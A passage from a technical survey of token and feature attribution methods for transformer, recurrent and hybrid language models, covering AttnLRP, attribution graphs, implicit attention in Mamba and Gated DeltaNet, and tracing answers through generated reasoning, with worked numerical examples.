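The product rule conserves relevance, but the softmax rule does not. Achtibat and colleagues argue that it shouldn't, because a softmax gives positive weights even when all its inputs are zero, and some of the relevance belongs to this built-in constant. Earlier rules that forced the softmax to conserve relevance led to numerical instability. However, they treat the standard deviations as constants, because a linear approximation around the actual input would assign about 99% of the relevance to a constant.

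The table shows results for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Achtibat and colleagues replaced tokens in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and measured the area between the two curves. A larger area is better, and a negative one means the tokens ranked lowest mattered more.

| Method | Film reviews | Next word on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | −0.64 | −3.49 |
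| Rollout weighted by gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| Relevance with frozen attention | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |

Much of AttnLRP's advantage over frozen attention seems to come from parts of the model other than attention. Besides its softmax rule, AttnLRP changes how relevance passes through other products in the network. In a question-answering test, its top-ranked token lay in the answer in 96% of cases for Mixtral, a model that sends each token to selected "expert" blocks, compared with 50% for the frozen version. For Flan-T5, which has only standard attention layers, the figures were 94% and 91%.

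Under these rules, a path loses half of its relevance at every head, so two paths that cancel in the model may not cancel in the relevance scores. Suppose the layer 2 head in the cancelling example multiplies the vector it copies by −0.9 instead of −1. The final number entry is then 0.1, all of it from "key". The path through one head carries 1 × ½ = 0.5 and the path through two heads carries −0.9 × ¼ = −0.225, so "key" gets a relevance score of 0.275. Under the softmax rule, adding the same number to all attention scores also changes how relevance is divided among the positions, even though the attention weights stay the same.

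*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes the procedure as the input multiplied by a modified gradient. The procedure therefore takes about as long as an ordinary backward pass, whereas deleting each token in turn needs one run of the model per token.

### When a token decides where attention goes

A prompt might contain the records "river: M" and "stone: K", followed by a question that ends in "river". The model should answer "M". The last word of the question determines which record an attention head attends to, but the head copies the answer from that record.

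Suppose an earlier layer has stored each record's word alongside its letter. At the final position, a record's attention score increases by 4 only if its word matches the question word. The softmax then gives a weight of 0.982 to "M" and 0.018 to "K". If the head copies only the letters and adds each letter's attention weight to that letter's logit, the logit of "M" exceeds that of "K" by 0.96.

| Token and replacement | Score with frozen attention | AttnLRP score | Actual change in the logit difference |
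|---|---|---|---|
| Final "river" becomes "stone" | 0 | 0.04 | −1.93 |
| "M" becomes "T" | 0.98 | 0.49 | −0.98 |
| "K" becomes "T" | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.02 |

Changing the question word has the largest effect because it reverses the answer, but every method that freezes attention, including DecompX and ALTI-Logit, assigns this word a contribution of zero. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) extends ALTI-Logit to the Llama models and also treats attention weights as constant. The word "river" in the record also gets a contribution of zero, because the head uses it to find the letter but does not copy it.

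AttnLRP does better in principle, but the head in this example is nearly saturated, so almost none of the relevance passes back through the softmax. This would be common if trained heads tend to saturate when they look something up. An attribution method should therefore be able to register a large change, such as swapping one word for another, as well as include the attention weights.

The same problem affects what counts as a correct explanation. One of Ferrando and colleagues' tests used sentences such as "After Lee and Evelyn went to the lake, Lee gave a grape to", where the next word should be "Evelyn". The test counts the earlier "Evelyn" as the deciding word, and ALTI-Logit always ranked it first. But the second "Lee" matters too, because if it were "Evelyn", the answer should be "Lee". A perfect result therefore shows that the method found the source of the copied name, but doesn't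 show that it found everything that determined the choice.

A score of zero for the question word correctly shows that the copied content did not come from that word, but it would be wrong to conclude that the word was irrelevant.

### Graphs of learned features

All these methods describe a prediction in terms of input tokens. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) use learned features instead. A feature is a unit that is inactive at most positions and ideally activates for one recognisable kind of content, such as words inside an acronym. They trained a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate the outputs of a model's feed-forward blocks using millions of these features, only about a hundred of which are active at any one position. Each feature reads the representation at one layer and can write to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all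 later ones.

For one prompt, they build an attribution graph. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features at each position, the candidate answers and error nodes, which stand for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of the source, and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the linear routes through heads and residual connections between the two. Edges can be negative. The edges into a feature, including those from error nodes, add up to its input before the activation threshold. Conservation thus holds at every node, and a researcher can follow the intermediate steps as well as the totals.

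For instance, after "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph has separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote their first letters, and then to the answer. The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" mainly affects where the heads attend. The graph cannot show this effect because it holds attention fixed.

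The researchers tested the graphs by changing features in the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first one off. This supports individual links well, but long chains less well. When the researchers made the same changes in the graph's linear version of the model, the effects one layer later were similar to those in the original, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they became less accurate with each further layer. The transcoder also misses part of the computation. When its features completely replaced the feed-forward blocks of an 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same in only half of the test prompts.

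Another problem is that the graph normally leaves out inactive features, even when their inactivity is important to the explanation. For example, Anthropic's models have features for being unable to answer, and features for well-known people suppress them. If a model invents an answer because of this suppression, the graph normally won't show the suppressed features.

Frozen attention causes the most obvious failures. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the answer without showing why the model attended to that token. In a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter "B" in the list of options but omits the step that identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues report that this omission makes many graphs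 "essentially useless". Newer work has often kept attention weights fixed, including *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which builds graphs for a Gemma model that processes both images and text.

### Explaining the attention weights

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain the attention scores themselves. A score depends on two representations at once, the one at the position that attends and the one at the position it attends to. If each is a sum of features, multiplying out the dot product gives one term for every pair:

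$$e_{ij} = \sum_f \sum_g a_f\, a_g\; v_f\, W_Q W_K^{\top} v_g^{\top} + \text{terms with constants and errors}$$

Here $f$ runs over the features at position $i$ and $g$ over those at position $j$, while $a$ is a feature's activity and $v$ is its vector. The formula leaves out the usual scaling. In the "river" prompt, most of the score of 4 would come from one pair, a feature for being asked about a river and a feature for the letter listed under "river". The explanation assigns the score to the pair, so there is no need to divide it between the two features.

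An explanation of a head's attention is useful only if that head mattered for the answer. The researchers therefore also compute how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph. This is difficult when an edge spans many layers, because the number of possible sequences of heads grows exponentially. They avoid this by describing the whole representation in terms of features after every layer, so that each edge spans only one. However, they lose the exact linearity through feed-forward blocks that transcoders provide.

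In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads matched features for names of aunts and uncles at both positions. The researchers removed this feature from the first "Sally", but only in those heads' attention score calculations. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. They had to change roughly 3% to 10% of all heads to get this effect. When they froze the other heads' attention, fewer than half as many were enough, because some of those heads had been compensating for the change. Attributing the prediction to one head at a time could miss this redundancy.

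Which heads attend to a token can carry information, as an example about bananas shows. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the relevant features receive strong input from rather general features at "banana", which do not explain why the answers differ. One group of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another when it does not. The researchers replaced "yellow" with "red" only in the part of the representation from which these heads compute their queries. This moved attention from the first group to the second and changed the answer to "No". The intervention is much stronger evidence than a plausible graph because it changes the proposed cause without changing the values that the heads copy.

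A position's attention weight depends on the scores of all positions, because the softmax makes them compete. A head may therefore attend to "M" because "M" has a high score or because every other position has a low one. The method computes terms, including negative ones, for all positions, but a person has to look for the important competitors. In the multiple-choice example, Kamath and colleagues found that heads attend to features marking a correct answer. They could not fully explain how the model computed those features, because error nodes hid inputs that came from other tokens.

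The number of terms is also large. With a hundred active features at each position, one head has 10,000 feature pairs for every pair of positions. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks instead for a few directions in which queries and keys match, and measures how much of each attention score they explain. Some of these directions represent categories of meaning, and others represent which items in a text belong together. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, similarly look for small sets of directions that earlier parts of a model write and that heads use to compute where to attend.

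Another option is to train the model further so that only a few links between positions remain active, as *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes. Accounting for 90% of the total attribution then took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than in ordinary GPT-2. The resulting explanations are easier to read, but they explain the retrained model, which may not compute its answers in the same way as the original.

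### Tokens or features

Token scores are still useful when a model is described by features. Attribution graphs begin with the tokens, as do the graphs that *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) uses to check a model's written reasoning. Multiplying the weights $w_{s\to t}$ along each path from a token to the answer and adding up the paths again gives a signed score for that token. The full edges $A_{s\to t}$ cannot replace the weights in this product, because they already include each feature's activity, which would be counted twice. Some of the answer's logit will be attributed to error nodes rather than to any token. Ameisen and colleagues studied a disguised request for malware in which almost all the nodes at the disguised words were error nodes, so they could not use the graph to trace the refusal back to the text.

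Tokens are the same units for every method, and anyone can replace one and run the model again, whereas features depend on the network that learned them. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active in all of them. Larger transcoders tended to split concepts more finely. Researchers often group similar features by hand to get a readable graph, which adds a judgement that token scores do not require.

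A token score, however, cannot show what information the model used from the token. The year "1945" may matter because the model copies it, or because the model identifies it as the correct answer and then copies the letter next to it. Features can distinguish these cases, and they can also be tested directly. In the small model Phi-1.5, Achtibat and colleagues used relevance to find a hidden unit associated with cold and another associated with sweets. When they switched off the first and strongly amplified the second, the model continued "Ice bears live in the" with "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". This shows that these units can steer the output, but because the second was amplified so strongly, the result is weak evidence of how much that unit matters in normal use.

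Token scores can still help identify cases where analyzing features is worth the effort. If replacing a word changes the answer greatly but the word's score with frozen attention is near zero, the word probably affects the answer by directing attention or by switching units on or off. One can then find the heads whose attention changed and examine the pairs of features behind their attention scores.

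## Recurrent and hybrid models that lack attention matrices

Rollout, attention flow and many of the other methods covered so far need attention weights from every layer, which many newer models do not have. These models replace most attention layers with recurrent layers, which read a text from left to right and keep a running summary called a state. The state stays the same size however long the text is, whereas an attention layer stores keys and values for every earlier token, and its computation grows with the square of the text's length.

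Hybrid models combine recurrent layers with attention layers. Qwen lists 64 layers for Qwen3.8-27B, its open model with 27 billion parameters. They are arranged in 16 groups, each with three layers of a recurrent type called Gated DeltaNet followed by one attention layer, so 48 of the 64 layers have no attention weights. In tests for *Jamba* (2024), an earlier hybrid, models with one attention layer for every seven recurrent layers did about as well as models with one for every three, the same ratio as in Qwen3.8-27B.

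### The matrix implied by a recurrence

The simplest recurrent layer handles one number per token:

$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + b_t x_t, \qquad y_t = c_t h_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the input, $h_t$ the state and $y_t$ the output. The factor $a_t$ sets how much of the old state the layer keeps, $b_t$ how strongly it writes the new token, and $c_t$ how strongly it reads the state. If the state starts at zero, substituting each state into the next gives

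$$y_t = \sum_{s \le t} c_t\,(a_t a_{t-1}\cdots a_{s+1})\,b_s\; x_s$$

The factor in front of $x_s$ is entry $(t, s)$ of an implicit interaction matrix. The layer never computes this matrix, but multiplying the inputs by it gives exactly the layer's output. For "key to cabinets", it might look like this:

| | key | to | cabinets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept from the old state, $a_t$ | – | 0.9 | 0.8 |
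| Writing strength, $b_t$ | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Reading strength, $c_t$ | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Matrix row at "key" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Matrix row at "to" | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Matrix row at "cabinets" | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.25 |

The entry for "key" at "cabinets" is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.36. The entries in this row sum to 0.69, whereas attention weights sum to 1. Dividing each entry by 0.69 gives shares of 52%, 12% and 36%.

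*The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2024) derives this matrix for Mamba, a widely used recurrent layer. Mamba computes $a_t$, $b_t$ and $c_t$ from the current token, so the matrix changes with the text, as attention weights do. Each channel, or entry of the vectors Mamba processes, has its own matrix. Within a channel, one quantity $\Delta_t$ controls both how much of the state is kept and how strongly the new token is written, since $a_t = \exp(\Delta_t A)$ and $b_t = \Delta_t B_t$, where $A$ is negative. Writing a token strongly therefore also erases much of what came before. With $A = -1$ and $B_t = 1$, a $\Delta_t$ of 0.1 keeps 90% of the state and writes the new token with strength 0.1, while a $\Delta_t$ of 2 keeps 14% and writes with strength 2.

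Treating $a_t$, $b_t$ and $c_t$ as constants causes the same kind of error as frozen attention, because tokens can erase earlier ones. Ali and colleagues prove that one Mamba channel can count the ones since the last zero in a sequence, which a single attention head working on single numbers cannot do. The channel does this when $a_t = x_t$ and $b_t = c_t = 1$. For the input 1, 1, 1, the output is 3 and the last row of the matrix is (1, 1, 1), so each token appears to contribute 1. But changing the middle token to 0 lowers the output by 2, because the zero also erases the first token's contribution.

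### Hidden attention as an attribution method

Ali and colleagues score input tokens by averaging each layer's matrices over channels, adding the identity matrix for the residual connection, and multiplying the resulting matrices across layers, as in rollout. They also adapt Chefer and colleagues' method, which uses gradients to make the scores depend on the predicted class.

Averaging across channels can hide a token's influence because positive and negative entries can cancel. $B_t$ and the reading strength can be negative, so a token may have an entry of 0.8 in one channel and −0.8 in another. Their average is zero, although the token affects both channels. The heat maps in the paper show absolute values, so readers can't tell from them which entries are negative.

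Adding the identity matrix is also harder to justify here than in attention rollout, where it gives the residual connection a weight of one half. In the example, the residual connection would get 1/1.69, or 59%, of the total at "cabinets", but only 13% if the reading strength there were 5 instead of 0.5. This difference could be informative if the matrix entries were in the same units as the residual connection, but the matrix leaves out the learned maps before and after the recurrence.

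### Adding the convolution and the gate

Before the recurrence in a Mamba block, a short convolution replaces the vector at each position with a weighted sum of that vector and the few preceding it. The SiLU activation function then multiplies each number $u$ by $\mathrm{sigmoid}(u)$, which is between 0 and 1. After the recurrence, a gate multiplies each channel by a number computed from the current token.

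Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, write all of these steps as matrices. For one channel, the combined matrix is

$$H = G\,\alpha\,Z\,M$$

where $M$ is the convolution, $Z$ holds the sigmoid factors, $\alpha$ is the recurrence matrix and $G$ holds the gate values. $Z$ and $G$ are diagonal, so they rescale positions without mixing them.

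The convolution can change the shares considerably. Suppose it gives half its weight to the current token and half to the previous one. If we ignore the activation and the gate, the shares at "cabinets" change from 52%, 12% and 36% to 43%, 32% and 25%. The share of "to" rises because its vector now also enters the state at the position of "cabinets", where the layer writes more strongly.

The gate multiplies a channel's whole row by the same number, so it changes how much each channel contributes but not the proportions within a channel. A gate value near zero removes a channel's contribution however large its entries are, and a negative value reverses the sign of every entry.

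Both papers tested their scores on Vision Mamba, an image classifier that treats patches of an image as tokens. They masked pixels in order of score and averaged the model's accuracy over different amounts of masking. In each cell, the first number is the average accuracy when the highest-scoring pixels are masked first (lower is better), and the second is the average when the lowest-scoring pixels are masked first (higher is better).

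| Method | Mamba, recurrence only | Mamba, whole block | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw matrices | 17.3 / 34.0 | 13.3 / 47.7 | 20.7 / 40.8 |
| Rollout | 18.8 / 41.9 | 12.8 / 50.0 | 20.6 / 43.5 |
| With gradients | 16.6 / 39.6 | 11.4 / 51.3 | 15.4 / 48.1 |

Including the whole block improved every score for Mamba. This is good evidence because the comparison is within the same model and the improvement appears in both masking orders. Comparisons with the transformer are weaker evidence. Ali and colleagues warn against using the test to compare models, and suggest that Mamba may simply be more sensitive to blacked-out patches.

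Wolf and colleagues also left out one component at a time and measured how well the highlighted area overlapped with the object's outline. The overlap was 62.5% with the full matrix, 62.4% without the activation, 55.8% without the gate and 50.6% without the convolution. Leaving out only the convolution was therefore worse than using the recurrence alone, which reached 53.2%. Normalization in BERT showed a similar pattern, where including only one of two steps made the scores worse. However, overlap with the outline measures whether an explanation is plausible, not whether it reflects what the model used, since a model may rely on the background.

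For text, the researchers tested Mamba models of 1.3 and 2.8 billion parameters on school science questions. The whole-block scores did about 2% better when the researchers added the highest-scoring tokens first, and 10% to 13% better when they removed the lowest-scoring tokens first.

The same approach works for other recurrent layers, including Griffin and RWKV. In RWKV, the weights are positive and the layer divides them by their sum. Before the gate is applied, they can therefore be read as proportions about as well as attention weights can. Wolf and colleagues simplify the RWKV case by ignoring a step that mixes each token's value with the previous token's.

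### LaTIM and contributions as vectors

For each pair of positions, *LaTIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) computes the vector that the earlier token adds to the layer's output, after the gate and the final linear map. It then scores this vector by its length or with ALTI, or combines the layers with ALTI-Logit. The channels stay separate until this last step, so opposite signs in two channels don't cancel as they can when signed matrices are averaged.

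The activation function complicates attribution because it acts on a sum of several tokens that the convolution has already mixed. Pitorro and Treviso approximate its effect by applying it to each token's part separately. With parts of 2 and −1, the true output is $\mathrm{SiLU}(1) = 0.73$, but the separate outputs add up to 1.49. Wolf and colleagues avoid this error by multiplying both parts by the sigmoid of their sum, which is also 0.73 here. Kobayashi and colleagues applied the same rule to feed-forward blocks.

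In a Mamba-2 model with 370 million parameters, the average error of LaTIM's approximation grew from 0.21 in the first third of the layers to 0.57 in the last third. These are absolute errors, so their importance depends on the size of the outputs. Pitorro and Treviso also retrained the model without the activation, which removes the error. The retrained model scored 83.3 on a standard scale of translation quality, compared with 83.6 for a model that had the same extra training but kept the activation.

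The LaTIM paper tests its method on two tasks where the relevant tokens are roughly known. In the copying task, a small model repeats a string of 50 tokens, and average precision measures how well the scores pick out the source of each copied token. In the translation task, the models have 370 million parameters, and the alignment error rate compares the scores with German–English word pairs that people chose.

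| Method | Copying, Mamba-1 | Copying, Mamba-2 | Alignment error, Mamba-1 | Alignment error, Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden attention | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| LaTIM, vector length | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LaTIM, ALTI | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| LaTIM, ALTI-Logit | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| MambaLRP | 0.22 | – | 0.47 | – |

*Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) describes how MambaLRP adapts the usual rules of relevance propagation to Mamba's activation, recurrence and gate. The paper also notes that few studies have thoroughly examined explanation methods for Mamba.

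LaTIM clearly beats hidden attention, but the copying test is not fully independent of the heat maps it is used to judge. The maps showed that the models often drew on a neighbour of the copied token, so Pitorro and Treviso counted neighbouring positions as correct too, which is reasonable for a layer with a convolution.

In translation, ALTI-Logit, which combines all layers, has a higher error rate than LaTIM's single-layer scores. The comparison favours single layers because it uses each method's best layer, which can't be identified without knowing the correct alignments. A whole-model attribution should also credit other words that influenced the translation, but this test counts that credit as an error. The result therefore neither supports ALTI-Logit in Mamba nor shows that combining layers is a mistake.

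The factors $a_t$ shrink old information, but a trained Mamba model can evidently set them so that early tokens last. In a test where a text listed two keys with a number for each, the 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 found the right number 65% of the time when the requested key came first and 47% when it came second. (The paper's main text states the opposite, but its table and appendix both give this result.) In a task of finding the most frequent words in a text, LaTIM also gave the first few occurrences of a word much higher scores than later ones.

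### Negative entries in Gated DeltaNet

The recurrent layers in Qwen3.8 work differently from Mamba's. In Gated DeltaNet, each head's state $S_t$ is a matrix that stores values under keys. As *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains, the layer looks up what the state already returns for the new key and writes only the difference from the new value:

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,\big(v_t - \alpha_t S_{t-1}k_t\big)\,k_t^{\top}$$

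where $\alpha_t$ sets how much of the state the layer keeps and $\beta_t$ how much of the difference it writes. A query $q_t$ reads out $S_t q_t$. Unrolling the recurrence again gives one number for each pair of positions:

$$m_{ts} = \beta_s\, k_s^{\top}\Big[\prod_{r=s+1}^{t}\alpha_r\big(I - \beta_r k_r k_r^{\top}\big)\Big]\,q_t$$

with the factors in the product ordered from left to right. Each later token $r$ removes some of what the state held under similar keys.

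This removal can produce negative entries. Suppose the layer stores the value "M" under the key (1, 0) and then "K" under the overlapping key (0.6, 0.8), with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ equal to 1. The query (0, 1) then returns 0.8 times the vector for "K" minus 0.48 times the vector for "M". Dividing each entry by their sum would give shares of 250% and −150%. The negative entry comes from correcting for the overlap between the keys, and does not by itself mean that "M" made the model's answer less likely.

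### Combining recurrent and attention layers

To combine scores across a hybrid model's layers, the scores must mean the same thing in both kinds of layer. Multiplying attention weights by raw recurrence matrices does not meet this condition, because only the attention weights are always positive and sum to one. A better option is to score both kinds of layer with ALTI, including the residual connection, and multiply the resulting tables. One could also carry vectors through all layers, as DecompX does, with the gates held constant too. Pitorro and Treviso expect that LaTIM can be extended to DeltaNet, but say that hybrid layers may need an adapted method. *DELTATRACE* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), described in the next section, handles both kinds of layer with a different approach.

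The attention layers in these models may also need different treatment. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that the attention layers of Qwen3.5, whose architecture Qwen3.8 builds on, have a gate on their output, and reports that such a gate cut the share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. This should weaken the attention sinks that distort rollout, although a layer score must then include the gate. The structural bias towards early tokens would remain because recurrent layers, like attention layers, pass information from any earlier position to any later one. A 64-layer hybrid therefore has as many paths as a 64-layer decoder with attention throughout.

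Intervention experiments on hybrid models show that the recurrent layers cannot be left out of an explanation of how these models mix context. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) disabled each kind of layer in Qwen3.5 and measured how much worse the model predicted the text. Disabling attention did more harm when the model had to retrieve an answer from the text, while disabling the recurrent layers did more harm in ordinary language modelling.

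Recurrent layers influence even what attention retrieves. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) identifies a block of these layers that determines which entry an attention layer retrieves. Transplanting the recurrent state from another run redirected the retrieval. Methods that freeze attention would miss this effect, just as they assigned no credit to the question word "river" in the previous section's example.

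Some retrieval doesn't pass through attention. *The Key Handoff* (2026) studied questions that take two steps, such as finding out who has the ball and then where that person is. In four hybrids, recurrent layers carried the person's name to an attention layer, where a few heads looked up the place. But writing a different fact into the recurrent state after the last attention layer also moved the answer towards that fact. An attribution based only on attention layers would miss this route. The route is possible only in hybrids that end with recurrent layers, which excludes Qwen3.8-27B because its last layer is an attention layer.

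## Tracing an answer back through generated text

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, each token it generates becomes part of the input for the next one. A word in the prompt can therefore affect the answer by changing what the model writes in between. Methods that combine layers, such as rollout and DecompX, don't capture this indirect effect. They trace a prediction back to the tokens present when the model made it, and treat generated tokens like any other input. A trace that reaches a generated token ends there, without showing which earlier tokens led the model to write it.

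Suppose a prompt asks for twice 6, written as a word. The model writes "12" and then answers "twelve". The first two rows of the table show how much each generated token draws directly on earlier tokens, as shares that sum to one.

| | "6" | "words" | "12" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "12", direct | 0.90 | 0.10 | – |
| "twelve", direct | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| "twelve", all paths back to the prompt | 0.77 | 0.23 | – |

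Direct attribution gives "12" 80% of the credit for "twelve". Of the two prompt tokens, "words" gets 15% and "6" gets 5%, so "words" appears three times as important. But 90% of the credit for "12" belongs to "6", and only 10% to "words". Including the path through "12" raises the score of "6" to 5% + 80% × 90% = 77%, and that of "words" to 15% + 80% × 10% = 23%. Direct attribution therefore ranks the two prompt tokens in the wrong order.

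For longer texts, let row $t$ of a matrix $A$ hold the direct scores of the tokens before token $t$, with zeros in the rows of prompt tokens. The sum over all paths is then

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A\,(I-A)^{-1}$$

The series ends because a token can depend only on earlier tokens, so no path is longer than the text. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) apply this formula to scores from any method that explains a single predicted token. They set negative scores to zero and rescale each row to sum to one, which keeps the products stable, as in rollout.

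They tested the result by deleting prompt sentences, starting with the highest-scoring, and averaging the probability the model still gave its output, so a lower average is better. Adding indirect paths helped in all 80 comparisons they report for their main models and datasets, but by very different amounts. For Qwen3-8B on MoreHopQA, a set of questions that take several steps, it lowered the average from 0.305 to 0.230 when the direct scores came from masking sentences, but only from 0.383 to 0.369 when they came from combining attention and gradients.

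Tracing an answer back through generated text relies on the same assumptions as rollout, applied to tokens instead of layers. It treats "12" as passing on its sources in a ratio of 9 to 1, whatever the answer takes from it. Non-negative scores are a more serious problem in reasoning than elsewhere, because models often write steps that they then reject. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,260 reasoning texts from five models. Models trained to reason checked a step soon after writing it about 19 times per text, and most of their incorrect steps did not feed into the final answer. If a model writes "8? No, 7", a graph with only non-negative scores can only count the influence of "8" as support for what follows.

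### Computing paths through long texts

Filling the matrix $A$ takes one attribution per generated token, and a model's reasoning can run to thousands of tokens. FlashTrace, which Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, explains a whole span $S$ of tokens at once. If $v_j$ is the vector that a head copies from position $j$, its total contribution to the span is

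$$\sum_{i\in S} a_{ij}\,v_j \;=\; v_j \sum_{i \in S} a_{ij}$$

The method therefore processes each vector once, however long the span is. It uses ALTI's measure of closeness to compare the total with the sum of the span's representations. For an output of 5,000 tokens, this took under 20 seconds, compared with over 38 minutes for information flow routes applied token by token. However, contributions to different tokens in the span can cancel when added.

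FlashTrace first explains the answer, then explains the reasoning with each token weighted by the score it has just received. Let $w_I^{(k)}$ be the prompt tokens' scores in round $k$, and $\rho_k$ the share that round gave to reasoning tokens. The final scores are

$$w_{\text{final}} = w_I^{(0)} + \rho_0\, w_I^{(1)} + \rho_0\rho_1\, w_I^{(2)} + \dots$$

In the example, $\rho_0$ is 0.8, and the first two terms give 0.77 and 0.23 again. Pan and colleagues normally stop after the second term, so they lose any credit that the second round still assigns to reasoning tokens.

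Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, keep all the paths. Their method, VTRACE, is for models that read both images and text. It scores the direct effect of token $i$ on a later token $j$ by

$$W_{ij} = \frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L} \frac{\big[\sum_h a_{ji}^{l,h}\; \tilde f_i^{\,l,h}\cdot \Delta_j^{l}\big]^+}{\|\Delta_j^{l}\|}$$

where $\Delta_j^l$ is the vector that attention adds at position $j$ in layer $l$. The vector $\tilde f_i$ is what a head copies from position $i$, minus the average over input tokens of the same kind, image or text. VTRACE divides $W$ by its largest entry to get $\hat W$ and adds up all paths:

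$$R = \gamma \hat W + \gamma^2 \hat W^2 + \dots = (I-\gamma \hat W)^{-1} - I$$

with $\gamma$ controlling how much longer paths count.

The scores for a token need not sum to one here, so the sum can grow with the number of paths. If $\gamma$ is 1 and every entry of $\hat W$ between an earlier and a later token were $w$, two tokens $g$ positions apart would get $w(1+w)^{g-1}$. With $w = 0.05$, that is 0.05 for neighbours and about 6.3 at a distance of 100, which is the familiar bias towards early tokens. VTRACE's token score happens to offset it:

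$$u_r = \Big(1 + \sum_{i<r} R_{ir}\Big)\sum_{j \in T} R_{rj}$$

where $T$ is the set of tokens to explain. With equal entries, the first factor is $(1+w)^{r-1}$, which exactly cancels the growth in the second, so every earlier token gets the same score. In exchange, a token gets credit for what passes through it as well as for what starts there. VTRACE finally rescales the image scores against the text scores, based on how much the response's probability falls when one masks all the image tokens, all the text tokens or both.

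In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the relevant evidence is an officer's cap in a photograph. Direct attribution ranked the cap 164th of 176 image patches. Using the single strongest path, the kind RIFT looks for, raised it to 51st, and adding up all paths raised it to second.

FlowTracer asks a different question, namely which reasoning tokens carry information from the prompt to the answer. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, use it to decide which tokens to emphasise in training. The weight $W_{ik}$ is the attention that token $k$ pays to an earlier token $i$, averaged over layers and heads. FlowTracer first computes the total weight of all paths from each token to the answer,

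$$h(i) = \sum_{k>i} W_{ik}\,h(k), \qquad h = 1 \text{ at the answer}$$

and then rescales the links:

$$W'_{ik} = \frac{W_{ik}\,h(k)}{h(i)}$$

The rescaled weights of the links leaving a token sum to one, so flow is conserved, and links that don't lead to the answer get a weight of zero. One unit of flow is first divided equally among the prompt tokens. The flow of reasoning token $k$ is then $f(k) = \sum_{i<k} f(i)\,W'_{ik}$.

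In the example, $h$ is 0.77 for "6" and 0.23 for "words", the same as their all-path scores. Each token starts with half the flow. "6" sends 0.72/0.77, or 94%, of its flow through "12", while "words" sends 0.08/0.23, or 35%, so "12" carries 64% of the total. Starting with equal flow ignores that "6" matters more than three times as much as "words". This may be acceptable for ranking reasoning tokens, but $h$ would be a better score for prompt tokens.

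### What averaging over layers loses

FlowTracer and VTRACE average over layers before they add up paths, so they lose the order of the layers. Suppose a model has two layers and no residual connections, and tokens attend only to themselves unless stated otherwise. If B attends to A in layer 1 and C attends to B in layer 2, C ends up with A's vector. If C attends to B in layer 1 and B attends to A in layer 2, C gets nothing from A, because B did not yet have A's vector when C attended to B.

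| | Averaged weight, A to B | Averaged weight, B to C | Path product | Actual share of A at C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B reads A first | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| C reads B first | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

Rollout gets both cases right because it multiplies the layers in order.

When a model generates text, what a position holds after the last layer determines the next token, and every later position can read that token from layer 1 onwards. Information that arrives too late to move up through the layers can therefore still reach later positions through the generated text. An accurate graph would need one kind of link for movement through the layers and another for the choice of a token, but an averaged matrix treats them as the same.

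The averaged links are also off by one position. The model predicts token $k$ at position $k-1$, but the formulas for FlowTracer and VTRACE use the attention at position $k$. That attention shows what information the model gathered after producing the token, not why it produced it. The error may be small if neighbouring positions attend to similar tokens. Walker and Ewetz avoid this error because their direct scores explain the prediction of each token.

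In each round, FlashTrace adds up scores across layers and attributes all the information at a position to the token there. Attribution under this "no mixing" assumption did worse than ALTI-Logit in GPT-2 XL when the deciding word was far away. FlashTrace's extra rounds trace information through reasoning tokens, but not from one prompt token to another.

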